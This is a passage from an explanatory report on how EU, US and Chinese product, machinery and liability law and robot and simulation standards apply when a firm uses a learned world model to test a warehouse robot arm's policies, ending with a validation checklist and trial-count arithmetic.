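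The AI Act requires the supplier of a general-purpose model to agree in writing what information and access it will give to the maker of a high-risk system. The Omnibus exempts free, open-source components from this duty, unless they are general-purpose models. But the duty no longer applies to robots, and the Commission does not have to add it to the Machinery Regulation, so a robot maker who wants NVIDIA's failure data has to ask for it.

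A developer that gives a model away can still fall under machinery law. The Machinery Regulation covers products that a company supplies commercially, "whether in return for payment or free of charge", and its definition of a safety component includes software. A company that published weights specifically as a collision filter for robots could therefore have a manufacturer's duties. Nano's developer is unlikely to have these duties, because the model card tells users not to treat Nano's outputs as safety-certified.

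### When someone changes the robot later

Suppose the warehouse retrains the policy on its own recordings, and the arm now swings faster. The warehouse takes on the maker's duties if the maker did not foresee the change, the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and dealing with that hazard or risk requires either new guards that involve altering the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength.

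This definition suits a mechanical change better than a new set of weights. If the retrained policy drops more glasses and the remedy is more training, the risk has increased but the robot doesn't need a new guard, so the change may not count. The threshold is lower for a distributor, which becomes the manufacturer if its modification might affect compliance at all. A reseller that retrained the policy could therefore be responsible even if a warehouse that made the same change would not be.

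### Who pays after an accident

If a falling glass cuts a worker, the new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, requires the worker to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not that the firm was careless. If the firm withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the robot was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the worker shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The firm's generated trials could be used as evidence against it.

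The firm can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although EU countries may restrict this defence. It would be hard to use here, because published tests already show that world models predict false successes and miss the points where policies start to fail.

The directive excludes free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. If the firm builds a hobbyist's model into the robot, the firm, not the hobbyist, is liable for the model's defects. NVIDIA's position is less certain, since it charges nothing for Nano but sells the hardware that runs it. If the firm used Nano only for testing, the worker's claim against NVIDIA probably fails regardless of this exclusion, because the model was never part of the robot. Licence disclaimers cannot take away the worker's rights, though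 they can determine which company bears the cost.

### The United States and China

The United States has no general approval procedure for industrial robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no robot-specific standard and relies on its general machine-guarding rules and on each employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. The warehouse therefore has a larger share of the regulatory responsibility than in Europe, while the robot maker mainly faces lawsuits under state law.

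China's Product Quality Law makes producers liable for injuries from defective products but, like the EU directive, gives them a defence if science could not yet detect the defect. China's industry ministry has also set up a committee to write standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI. None of this specifies how accurate a world model must be.

### What robot standards ask for

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218:2025. Part 1 applies to companies that make the robot, and Part 2 to companies that build it into a work cell. They require a risk assessment, reliable safety functions, verified stopping performance, and limits on contact where people share the space. Most of these checks cover functions that work the same way whichever policy is running, which is a good reason to keep the laser scanner separate from the learned policy. Neither part includes a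 procedure for accepting results from a learned simulator.

Humanoids need different rules from robot arms because cutting the power, the usual way to stop an arm in an emergency, can make a balancing robot fall on someone. ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that actively keep their balance.

### How other fields judge a simulation

Regulators of automated vehicles already accept simulated tests under certain conditions. The United Nations guidelines for validating automated driving combine them with track tests, road tests, an audit of the developer and monitoring in use. The developer has to state what the simulation is for, document its data and assumptions, check the software, compare simulated results with physical tests, and estimate the remaining uncertainty. The simulated results count only within the range those comparisons cover. The EU requires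 a similar assessment for fully automated vehicles under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426.

Under ASME V&V 40, a standard for medical-device simulation, the amount of evidence needed to support a simulation depends on how strongly it influences a decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. If the firm uses its world model to discard the worst eight of ten policies before real trials, modest evidence is enough. If generated trials are the only basis for selling the arm, the firm needs very strong evidence.

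Applied to the arm, these criteria give a short checklist:

| Item | What the firm would write down | Can present benchmarks fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Discard weak policies; never approve a release | No, the firm has to decide |
| Validated range | These glasses, positions, speeds, cameras and lighting | No, they cover other robots and tasks |
| Measured error | Closed-loop results paired with real trials | They supply the method and scores, but not the firm's figure |
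| Uncertainty | Error ranges, and variation between repeated runs | Partly, since many report neither |
| Judge's error | How often the program scoring the videos is wrong | Partly, for the tasks they tested |
| Exact version | Weights, precision, software and settings | No, the firm records these |
| Origin of the data | Full records for post-training, incomplete ones for pretraining | No, because part of NVIDIA's data is private |
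| Injuries to people | Whether the model shows a collision when one would happen | No, there are too few real cases to compare |

Measured error is the hardest item to supply for a good policy. To be 95% confident that its policy drops fewer than 1% of glasses, the firm needs 299 trials on the real arm without a drop, because 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. To be equally confident that the world model misses fewer than 10% of real drops, it needs 29 real drops, all of which the model predicts correctly, because 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05. If the policy drops 1% of glasses, collecting 29 drops takes about 2,900 real trials, nearly ten times as many as testing the arm directly.

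The firm could collect examples of dropped glasses faster by wetting the glasses or weakening the grip. That would show whether the model recognises those kinds of failure, but not the ones that will happen in the warehouse. Validation is more worthwhile if the firm can reuse it for many later policies, but it must still check that each new policy fails in ways the earlier comparisons covered.
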